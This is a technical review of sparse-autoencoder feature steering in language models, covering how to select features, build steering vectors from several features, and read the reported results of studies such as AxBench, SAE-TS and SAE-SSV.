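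Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries that score higher on one of these measures also steer better. They trained 90 dictionaries, covering five designs and six sparsity levels on each of three models. They scored each dictionary on how well its labels predicted feature activity and on steering, using AxBench's scale for the latter. In about 65% of pairs of dictionaries, the one with the better labels also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance.

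### The dispute over sparsity

The connection between labels and steering was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries. Wang's team measured it with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if ranking by labels and ranking by steering put every pair of dictionaries in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if the two outcomes are equally common.

| Active features per token | Kendall's coefficient | Pairs ranked in the same order |
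|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 dictionaries, and only the result for 50 active features is clearly more than chance. The rows also combine three language models. A model that is easier both to label and to steer would raise the coefficient even if better labels did not improve steering within that model.

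Jørgensen and Hansen wondered whether AxBench had underrated features because it used dictionaries with many active features. They compared denser dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B with very sparse ones that had about 10 active features per token. Sparsity made little difference to the steering scores, and they contrast this with Wang's result.

The two findings are compatible because Wang's team asked whether well-labelled features also steer well at a given sparsity, while Jørgensen and Hansen asked whether steering gets worse as sparsity changes. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only features that closely matched a human-written tag, which would remove many badly labelled features from any dictionary and could hide a difference that would appear in Wang's less selective sample. So there is no strong reason to reject a denser dictionary if its features have good labels. Someone who can compare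 dictionaries only by their average label score has more reason to trust that score when the dictionaries are sparse.

### Which changes have improved steering

| Change | Fault it targets | Closest evidence on steering |
|---|---|---|
| L2 weight penalty | Disagreement between runs | Success rose from 6.3% to 13.0% among labelled features in Pythia-70M |
| Aligned training | Disagreement and dead features | Better concept removal in most settings |
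| Archetypal directions | Disagreement between runs | None on generated text |
| Matryoshka nesting | Splitting and absorption | Better concept removal |
| Training on paired texts | Features that mix concepts | More female pronouns at low strength, from the last layer |
| Concept bottleneck | Missing concepts and weak features | 14.5% gain in image-related models |

Only the weight penalty has improved steering across a random sample of features in a language model, and a smaller dictionary might have improved it as much. Matryoshka nesting has the best evidence of fixing the faults it targets, so it is the most promising candidate for a proper steering test. Such a test would give each design the same number of surviving features, steer the same model towards the same list of concepts, and choose the steering strengths on prompts separate from those used for scoring. Wang and colleagues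 came closest to this with the 90 dictionaries they trained, but those dictionaries include none of the six changes in the table.

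## Choosing a feature by what it causes

Many features steer badly whatever the dictionary's design, so someone has to find the ones that work. Choosing features that are active on texts about the wanted subject often fails, because a model has to represent the text it has read as well as prepare what to write next, and different features can do these two jobs.

A feature that is active on the word "sail", for example, may only record that the last word was "sail", which helps later layers predict "boat" or the ending "ing". If so, turning it up won't make the model mention the sea in a bedtime story.

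*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that activity can be a very poor guide to the effect of steering. The study took the directions whose activity was most strongly linked to a task, as someone searching for a feature would, and steered with them. Across 380 cases in four models, the score based on activity was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. Depending on the model, the score also had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, so turning the feature up would have pushed the output in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

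An attribution score estimates how a small change in the feature would change the output. In a test that used small changes, the score had the right sign every time. At five times the maximum activation, attribution was still closer to the steering effect than activity was in at least 95% of cases, though it may still have been far off.

### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues defined two scores that separate features by role. Both rely on the logit lens, a shortcut that skips the remaining layers and applies the model's last step directly to a vector. For a decoder direction d, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

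ℓ(d) = W_U · LN(d)

LN is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the matrix that normally turns the last activation into scores for the next token. L is the list of the 20 highest-scoring tokens, which the direction would promote if the later layers passed it on unchanged.

The input score measures whether a feature responds to the same words that its direction points to. The team took up to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia that strongly activate the feature and noted the most active token in each. The score is the share of these tokens, T, that are also in L:

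S_in = |T ∩ L| / |T|

The output score measures what happens when someone turns the feature up:

1. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
2. The code raises the feature by 10 times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt.
3. Among the 20 tokens in L, the code finds the one that ranks highest as the next token, and records its rank r and its probability p.
4. It computes P = (1 − r/V) · p, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
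5. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

In practice, the output score is the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely of the 20 tokens. Without steering, these tokens usually have almost no probability after a neutral prompt, so the team skips the unsteered run. Running the model only once takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor. The token's rank also hardly affects the score. If the token has rank r and probability p, at least r tokens have a probability of p or more, so r · p can't exceed 1. The rank can therefore lower the score by at most 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, this limit is about 0.000004.

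The "primary" feature described earlier, from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature from layer 22, whose direction points to "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At a high strength, it only repeated "hair". A high output score therefore shows that a feature can force its words into the text, but the text may not be fluent at every strength.

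Input scores are high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third. Part of this pattern may come from the logit lens, which skips only a few layers near the end of the model but nearly all of them near the start. A low output score in an early layer could mean that the lens gives the wrong tokens for the feature's direction. Arad's team reply that many early features have a coherent list of top tokens. But so does the "primary" feature, and its list shows what activates it rather than what it makes the model write.

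The score also helps within the later layers, so it does more than pick out late features. The team counted how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. Features in the later layers averaged about 0.8 appearances per text, while those with the highest output scores averaged between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is somewhat circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that the output score uses.

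A few features score high on both measures, but turning them up typically makes the model write a word that often accompanies the feature's main word. When the team turned up a feature for "contact", the model kept writing "lenses". A feature for "long" produced "term", and one for "missions" produced "statement". A high input score is therefore a warning sign even when the output score is good.

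### How much of the gain comes from filtering

Arad's team then steered Gemma-2-9B with AxBench's features, dropping those whose output score fell below a threshold. They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad's own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
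| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, the score is 2.9 times what Wu and colleagues published at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31. It is only 1.9 and 1.2 times the score from Arad's own unfiltered run. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over the published score was present without any filtering.

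Along with the differences in grading and strength, the order of averaging probably explains some of that head start. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five test responses, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose a "hair" feature produces two responses. One is all about hair but ignores the request, and is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The other answers the request without mentioning hair, and is rated 0, 2 and 2. Both responses score 0 under AxBench's method, so the feature does too. Under Arad's method, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and the feature scores 1.2, even though neither response both answers the request and mentions hair.

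With the same ratings, Arad's scoring method can never give a lower score than AxBench's. Arad's team took the trained methods' scores from Wu's results, so comparing the filtered features with those methods is unsafe. Even at face value, the filtered features' score of 0.546 at layer 20 is 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630. Arad's team report 90.7% of the best method, which matches the ratio to LoRA's 0.602 instead. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1 (0.470 against 0.401) but not LoRA (0.580). Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

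Filtering also doesn't make any feature steer better. It removes weak features and their concepts from the evaluation, whereas prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 were scored on all 500 concepts. In Arad's random sample of features from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, and the best AxBench scores come from a threshold of 0.1. If half the concepts passed and the rest counted as zero, the filtered score of 0.546 would fall to 0.273, slightly below the unfiltered score.

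The filter is still useful for spotting, within seconds, features that will probably fail. Improving the result for a given concept would require choosing the feature with the highest output score from several candidates. The AxBench test couldn't show how well that works because it supplies only one feature per concept.

### Describing a feature by its output

The output score ignores the feature's label, so a feature with a wrong label can pass easily. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked for better labels. They had GPT-4o mini describe features from three kinds of evidence:

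- *Activating passages*, the usual source.
- *VocabProj*, the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction and the 50 it ranks lowest.
- *TokenChange*, the tokens whose scores change most when the code clamps the feature high on 32 random pieces of text.

To test a description, the team steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. They then gave the three sets of text to a language model judge, which picked the one that best matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The team adjusted the steering strengths so that each feature changed the next-token probabilities by a similar amount, because otherwise the judge might have picked the most distorted text.

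For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time using descriptions from activating passages, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Activating passages were better for predicting which texts turn a feature on. Descriptions that combined the sources beat the best single source on both tests, by 6 to 10 percentage points on this model.

One of their examples shows why the combination helps. A feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but turning it up promoted the idea of war. Together, the two facts suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only the usual label would have expected turning it up to produce text about finance.

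Picking one text out of three is much easier than AxBench, because the other two come from random features and even a vague description can be enough. The team also didn't test whether people who choose features by these descriptions get better steered text. But VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication per feature, so it can add a second label to every feature in a dictionary with little compute.

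### Matching features to human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen relied mainly on activity to match features to Stack Exchange tags, and still found features that steer well. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share was above a threshold, the feature "predicted" the tag. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the one that gave the highest match score:

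F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. The calibrated version uses

w = (1 − π₀)/π₀ · π/(1 − π)

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a constant. This makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which makes false alarms costly for all but the rarest tags.

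Suppose users have tagged 100 of 10,000 posts with "baseball", so w is about 10. One feature picks out 80 of the tagged posts and 20 others. A second picks out 50 tagged posts and no others. The first feature has the higher ordinary F1 score, 0.80 to 0.67, but the second has the higher calibrated score, 0.67 to 0.42.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They tuned these settings by checking steered text at layer 32 on seven of the eleven forums. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning. Steering improved at both layers.

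When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, results were only slightly worse. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the method finds better features as well as better labels.

This seems to contradict Arad's team, who concluded that activity does little to predict which features steer well. The likeliest explanation is that the two teams measured different kinds of activity. The input score uses only the most active token in a sentence, which favours features for particular words. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that stay active through much of a post, which favours features for its subject. Steering adds the direction at every token, which resembles how a subject feature normally behaves. Wu and colleagues, who saw no improvement in steering when they chose features by detection, also used the highest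 activation in each text. Nobody has yet compared the two measures on the same concepts, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The scores are not directly comparable with AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop badly matched tags, and they chose each strength using 15 requests rather than AxBench's five, which made them less likely to pick one that did well by chance.

Steering with an accurately labeled feature doesn't guarantee a useful reply. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing, a reply that got full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction.

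### Change in token confidence

Wang and colleagues wanted a better guide than labels, since label quality and steering were only weakly linked across their 90 dictionaries (a rank correlation of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42). Their alternative, Δ Token Confidence, measures how much turning up a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. For the k most likely tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, they define

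C_k = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + … + log p_k)

and take the value with steering minus the value without it. They set k to 1, so the formula reduces to

ΔC = log(p_before / p_after)

where each p is the probability of whichever token is most likely at the time. If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.4. If it falls to 0.02, ΔC is 2.3. The team looked for large changes in either direction, using the neutral prompt "From my experience," and a factor of 10.

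A feature's score under this criterion doesn't depend on which token the feature makes likely. A feature that makes "hair" 80% likely gets the same score as one that makes a comma 80% likely. The criterion finds features with strong effects, but someone still has to check that the effect is the right one.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
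| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

Wang's team report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains in these averages are only about 30%. The larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual dictionaries, where a small improvement on a low starting score can be a large percentage gain.

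The way they chose the features also favours their criterion. For each dictionary they formed several sets, ranging from the one to five most extreme features in each direction to the outer fifth of the ranking, and kept the set that scored best in the steering test. Some of the sets are so small that a few lucky responses could decide which one scored best. They then tested the output score on sets of the same size, although they had picked that size because it worked best for their own criterion. A fair comparison would fix the size in advance, or choose it on one group of features and report the score on another.

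Their most surprising conclusion, that label quality no longer matters once someone has selected the best steering features, rests on a correlation of −0.07 between label quality and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. Dictionaries with better labels tended to start with higher scores, which leaves less room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore doesn't show that good labels are useless for features that steer well.

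### Including a feature's neighbours

Some methods steer with many features at once, choosing those that rank highest by how differently they behave on examples with and without the wanted property. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) showed in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that such rankings miss useful features. They kept the first 50 of the top 100 features on Gemma-2-2B and replaced the rest with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100.

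They blame feature splitting. If a dictionary splits profanity among several features, one may rank high because it is often active and another low because it is rarely active, even though both push the text the same way. To correct for this, they go down the ranking and add each feature together with the features most similar to it in direction, until the set is full. Neighbours that are less similar to the main features get smaller weights.

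Liu and colleagues tried this with four ranking methods on three tasks: making text more positive or negative, reducing toxicity, and controlling how a model handles a conflict between its prompt and its own knowledge. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, for toxicity on Llama-2-7B. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. Adding random features instead of neighbours, or simply using more features, made the results worse, so similarity seems to help.

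Their examples make it less clear that the neighbours are parts of one split concept. For a feature about strong anger, the method added two sensible neighbours, one of them about profanity, with similarities of about 0.2, which is below the team's threshold of 0.24 for ruling out chance. For a feature about differing values in relationships, it added a neighbour about programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. Either the labels are wrong or similar directions can have unrelated meanings. The team also found that neighbours helped little when the original feature had nothing to do with the task.

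Steering with a single feature also pushes partly along the directions of its neighbours. *Look Before You Steer* uses this to explain why a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary can trigger refusals at a lower strength than an isolated one, provided that its neighbours also promote refusal. A low required strength therefore doesn't show that a feature acts alone.

### Effects that change with the context

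The output score and Δ Token Confidence each use a single prompt, so both rely on a feature doing roughly the same thing in every context. In the removal experiment mentioned earlier, Hoang and colleagues tested this in up to 64 contexts per feature. They compared features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, with features linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

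Only 25 of the 10,632 fact features with enough data, and 3 of the 239 operation features, changed the scores of possible next words in one consistent direction. The effects stayed within a few directions for 14% of fact features in a ReLU dictionary, 36% in a TopK dictionary and 30% in a Matryoshka dictionary.

This variation is less damaging for steering than it sounds. A good sailing feature should favour "boat" in one sentence and "wind" in another, and a feature with exactly the same effect everywhere would tend to make the model write "sail sail sail". The team also removed features instead of amplifying them, and used one layer of one model. Their results are still a good reason to test a feature on more than one prompt.

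*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes a way to predict which features will have consistent effects and disturb few other features. In GPT-2-small, the features it picked had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features when tested in new contexts. In Pythia-70M, they were reliably better only in consistency, and in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, only in disturbing fewer features. The best predictor also differed between models, so the method has to be refitted for each model and dictionary.

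### A procedure for choosing a feature

The evidence supports using cheap scores to make a shortlist and steered text to make the final choice:

1. *Collect 10 to 20 candidates for the subject.* Search labels based on promoted words as well as those based on activating passages. Add features that stay active through much of several example texts. If dictionaries are available for several layers, include layers from the middle of the model onwards.
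2. *Read the 20 tokens that each direction promotes.* Drop candidates that clearly point to another subject. In the middle layers, an unclear list is not a good reason to reject a feature.
3. *Compute the output score on several neutral prompts.* Use it to compare candidates for the same subject and to drop those near zero. A strict threshold such as 0.1 could remove useful middle-layer features, since Jørgensen and Hansen got good results at layer 17 with a threshold of 0.001. Between similar candidates, prefer the one with the lower input score.
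4. *Steer with the best few at several strengths.* Rate each reply for the concept, relevance and fluency, and combine the ratings for each reply before averaging. Choose the feature and strength together, because a feature's effect can change with strength.
5. *Test the winner on new requests.* Compare it with a prompt that asks for the same thing, and count subjects for which no feature passed as failures.

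At six seconds per prompt, scoring 20 candidates on three prompts takes six minutes. Testing three finalists at five strengths on ten requests means generating and rating 150 replies. The studies above give some support for each step, but none tested the whole sequence. Most of the effort should go into the fourth step, because the quicker scores are based on activity or the next token, and only steered replies show whether the feature brings in the subject while the model still answers the request.

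## Building a steering vector from several features

Testing candidates can find the best single feature, but that feature may cover only part of what someone wants. A subject such as sailing can have its own feature, while a tone or format usually affects many things at once, including adjectives, sentence openings and punctuation. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared texts full of praise with texts without it. The features that differed most included separate ones for encouragement, admiration, good wishes, recommendations and exclamation marks.

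Some narrow subjects have no feature of their own. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found no feature that responded only to London in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-9B. They had to combine three features, one each for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

### Aiming a vector at its effect on the text

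Steering with a feature doesn't always make that feature more active in the text the model writes. One feature that Chalnev's team studied responds to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The team therefore built vectors from measured effects, in a method they called SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS:

1. Take 50,000 steering vectors. The team used decoder directions from a larger dictionary for the same layer.
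2. Set each vector's strength so that the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5, and let the steered model write short texts.
3. Run the texts back through the model and a dictionary of 16,384 features. Record how much each feature's average activation differs from its average on unsteered text.
4. Fit a linear map that predicts these changes from the vector:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector at length 1, ŷ is the predicted change in every feature, and b is the part of the change that doesn't depend on the vector. M has one column for each feature, and column M_j points in the direction that raises feature j most per unit of length. The vector for feature j is

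s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. The second term pushes against the changes that steering tends to cause whatever its direction.

Inverting the map to solve for the vector that raises feature j and nothing else worked much worse than the formula above, scoring 0.12 on average against 0.36. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the formula can leave out effects on other features because these are already reflected in the data. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its recorded effect on any one feature is small.

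The scores come from a test in which base Gemma models continued the words "I think" while steered towards nine topics, such as weddings, anger and London. GPT-4o-mini rated each text for topic and coherence, and the team rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. On the London task with Gemma-2-2B, a single feature scored 0.006 and SAE-TS scored 0.538. Steering with the second term alone raised the coherence rating from about 0.64 to 0.72, but at high strength it also put a proper noun in almost every text. The team suspects that GPT-4o-mini gives higher ratings to texts that contain names, so part of the gain may come from how it rates.

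SAE-TS targets one feature, but its measurements also help show which features belong together. In an early check on a first-generation Gemma model, the team looked for features related to a wedding feature. Searching by similar effects found features that included ceremonies, venues, invitations and in-laws. Searching by similar decoder directions found a few of the same features and added only parents and siblings. This is one hand-picked example, but it gives a reason to prefer measured effects to the directional similarity that Liu and colleagues used to choose neighbours.

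### Feature guided activation additions

Soo and colleagues use the same SAE-TS map to build a vector aimed at a mixture of features. To choose the features, they encode ten texts that show the behaviour and ten that don't, average each feature's activation over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. They drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and features that peak on the start-of-text marker, then keep the one to eight features with the largest positive differences.

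| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature guided activation additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The new method scored best on eight of the nine topics with the smaller model, but on only four with the larger one. Soo's team chose the number of features separately for each topic, using the same kind of score, so their method had one more setting to tune than the others. The prompt "I think" contains no request, so these scores don't show whether a steered model would still respond to a request.

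Twenty example texts are very little data, but fitting the map takes a lot of computing. Each layer needs its own map, and Soo and colleagues could find public maps only for layer 12.

### A worked projection

A steering vector made in some other way can also be rewritten as a mixture of features. In the toy dictionary from earlier, travel is (1, 0, 0) and sailing is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose that texts about sailing have an average activation of (4.6, 4.8, 3), and contrasting texts about train journeys average (3, 0, 2). The difference-in-means vector is then (1.6, 4.8, 1).

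Projecting this vector onto sailing and travel means finding the weights a and b that bring

a × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + b × (1, 0, 0)

as close to it as possible. The second number requires 0.8a = 4.8, so a = 6. The first requires 0.6 × 6 + b = 1.6, so b = −2. The projection is (1.6, 4.8, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0, 1), which no mixture of the two features can produce.

The weights show, as the three raw numbers do not, that the vector pushes towards sailing but also away from travel. It pushes away from travel only because the contrasting texts were about trains. Someone who wants stories about long voyages can drop the travel term and steer with (3.6, 4.8, 0).

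The two weights must be solved for together because the directions overlap. The vector's dot product with the travel direction is 1.6, which wrongly suggests that the vector promotes travel.

### Removing noise from a difference-in-means vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, clean the examples before they build the vector. They encode every example, find the k features whose average activation differs most between the two sets, and set all the others to zero. They then decode, add back the reconstruction error and compute the vector as usual. For difference-in-means, this works out as

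v = Σ (ā⁺_j − ā⁻_j) d_j + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The sum runs over the k chosen features, ā⁺_j and ā⁻_j are feature j's average activations on the two sets, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average errors. If every feature is included, the formula gives the original vector. The method therefore removes only features that differ little between the sets, and it keeps everything the dictionary did not rebuild. In the worked example, the unexplained (0, 0, 1) would stay in the vector.

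The team tested six behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal, flattery and willingness to be modified. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, paired each question with a matching and a non-matching answer, and tested on 50 open questions. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behaviour. These are averages over the six behaviours:

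| Vector | Original | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report an improvement on most behaviours because they compare the original vector with the best k for each behaviour. They had no separate questions for choosing k, and a single answer changes a behaviour's score by two points. At any fixed k, difference-in-means improves little or not at all on average, and linear probes get worse.

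They also amplified the discarded features and found that steering usually worked less well. This shows that a lot of noise does harm, but the usual amount might make little difference. On Gemma-2-2B, they kept only 10 to 100 features. For difference-in-means, the average over three behaviours never fell below that of the original vector, while for linear probes it dropped from 6.7% to 5.3% with 10 features. A short list of features, together with the reconstruction error, may therefore be enough for a difference-in-means vector.

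### Why encoding the vector itself misleads

Feeding a finished steering vector to the encoder gives wrong answers about which features the vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found two reasons for this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, working mainly with a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

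The encoder was trained on activations. A steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's fixed offset largely determines which features activate. For the corrigibility vector, the two most active features were 4888 (95.0) and 15603 (36.3). The same two features were the most active for a vector of zeros, at 89.1 and 35.9.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Activations share a component whatever the text, and this component is strongly negative along the direction of feature 4888. The encoder has learned an offset of about 86 to cancel it. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the offset.

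The encoder also can't return a negative number. In the worked example, it would return 6 for sailing and 0 for travel instead of −2. The loss is large in practice, since 51.2% of the features that were active on the corrigibility examples were more active on the negative ones. A negative value for one feature can also produce a false positive for another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative examples, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004, with a similarity of −0.82, so the encoder gave 3517 a positive value even though it rarely responded to either set.

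Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two sets of activations before subtracting them, which keeps the encoder's input normal and allows negative differences. They didn't test this, but Zhao's and Soo's teams both encode first, so the criticism doesn't apply to their methods.

Soo's team nevertheless found that adding the negative features usually made steering worse. A good steering vector may not need negative weights, even though an accurate description of a vector does. Texts without praise can be about almost anything, so the features to suppress depend heavily on which contrasting texts someone wrote. For praise, the features to suppress included ones for possessive pronouns and humour.

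### Learning the weights from labelled text

The methods so far take the weights from averages. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, train them instead. They first rank features by how well each separates two classes of labelled text, comparing the variance between the classes with the variance within them, and keep 128. They train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data, average their weights and shorten the list further. The steering vector v starts as the difference between the two class averages on the remaining features. Training then minimises

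‖z + v − μ⁺‖² − ‖z + v − μ⁻‖² + L_LM + β‖v‖₁

where z is the encoding of a text from the unwanted class, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the wanted and unwanted classes, L_LM penalises disfluent text, and the last term favours small weights.

Expanding the two squares gives −2v·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus terms that don't involve v. The first part of the loss therefore keeps falling as v grows in the direction of the difference in averages, so the fluency term has to limit v's length. Consistent with this, 43.3% of outputs in the sentiment task were incoherent or off-task without the fluency term, compared with 13.3% for the full method.

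The tasks were turning negative text positive, left-leaning text right-leaning and true statements false. The sentiment data consisted of 10,000 generated film reviews, and the political data of about 13,000 matched pairs. These are the success rates, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, with the best of four other steering methods for comparison:

| Model | Sentiment | Politics | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
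| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% (best other 45.6%) | 60.5% (45.2%) | 34.1% (31.2%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.8% (41.2%) | 61.3% (45.4%) | 31.7% (24.6%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.5% (42.3%) | 55.0% (39.3%) | 27.2% (21.4%) |

None of the four baselines is an ordinary vector trained with the same loss, so the gains could come from the training rather than from the features. An ablation on Llama suggests that they do. The untrained vector built from the selected features had a success rate of 13.7%, hardly above the unsteered model's 12.3%, while an ordinary difference-in-means vector reached 45.6%.

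The trained vectors also made more outputs unusable on new data. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, success rose from 20.2% to 37.8%, but the share of unusable outputs rose from 16.7% to 28.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unusable share rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

### Adjusting the features separately for each reply

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, dispense with a fixed vector. They also work on queries instead of the residual stream. A query is a vector that determines which earlier tokens a given token draws information from. The team trains a small dictionary for each attention head in one middle layer, and averages the features of the labelled examples in each class to get a prototype, c_k. The model first writes an ordinary reply. The code encodes that reply as z and repeatedly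 adjusts z to raise

P(target) = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − c_k‖²)

where c_T is the target's prototype and the sum runs over all classes. It then decodes the result, and the model generates from there.

Each adjustment has the direction c_T − Σ P(k)c_k, which points from the weighted average of all the prototypes towards the target. With two classes, this is always along the difference between the two class averages, so the method becomes difference-in-means with a strength that varies by reply. With more classes, the direction also varies by reply.

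The first version steered feedback on C++ exercises towards one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. The pair used a dataset of 3,000 items, half of them for training, and compared this version with few-shot prompting and with the same procedure on ordinary queries. They concluded that the procedure with ordinary queries tended to mix several levels in one piece of feedback.

The successor paper, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, May 2026), adds a task that a program can check. Three models, each first fine-tuned on the task, had to describe a short, safe or long path through a text map. The dataset had 15,250 examples, 70% of them for training. For short paths on Qwen3-4B, few-shot prompting succeeded 29.3% of the time, a difference-in-means vector 53.9%, the optimisation on ordinary queries 54.0%,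 and the optimisation on sparse features 55.5%.

The sparse version beat the ordinary one in all nine combinations of model and target, but by at most 1.5 percentage points. It reduced mistakes more clearly, producing invalid paths 38.8% of the time on average, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary version. On TruthfulQA, the pair report results only for the version without a dictionary, which beat every fixed vector they tried.

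### Matching how often features are active

The method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* looks only at how often each feature is active. If feature i is active on a share p_i of the target texts and a share q_i of the starting texts, the two sets differ on that feature by

J_i = H((p_i + q_i)/2) − ½H(p_i) − ½H(q_i)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is zero when the two shares are equal, and grows as the feature becomes better at telling the sets apart. The aim is a vector that makes the total over all features as small as possible. To avoid generating text, the method estimates a vector's effect by passing it through the dictionary's own decoder and encoder. For a list of feature weights z, the change in the total is then roughly

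tᵀz + ½zᵀQz

The list t and the matrix Q come from the dictionary's weights and the measured shares. Q accounts for overlap between features, much as solving for a and b together did in the worked example. At each step, the algorithm adds the feature that reduces the total most, then solves for all the weights again. It skips any feature that would move the activity too far from that of general text.

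The main task was to write a question of a given type, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives, when the prompt didn't specify the type. The data consisted of 10,000 to 16,000 generated texts per type. The baselines were prompting and a version of Zhao's denoised vectors. On Gemma-2-9B, the average share of questions of the right type was 0.865 at layer 20, against 0.858 for the denoised vectors, and 0.946 at layer 31, against 0.884. Most of the gap at layer 31 comes from one type, questions about scope. Because the settings came from a search over the test scores, as described earlier, these differences are weak evidence that the more elaborate selection helps.

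### Whether the features beat an ordinary vector

The fairest test gives the same labels to a method with features and to one without.

| Work and task | Labelled data | Ordinary vector or query | With features |
|---|---|---|---|
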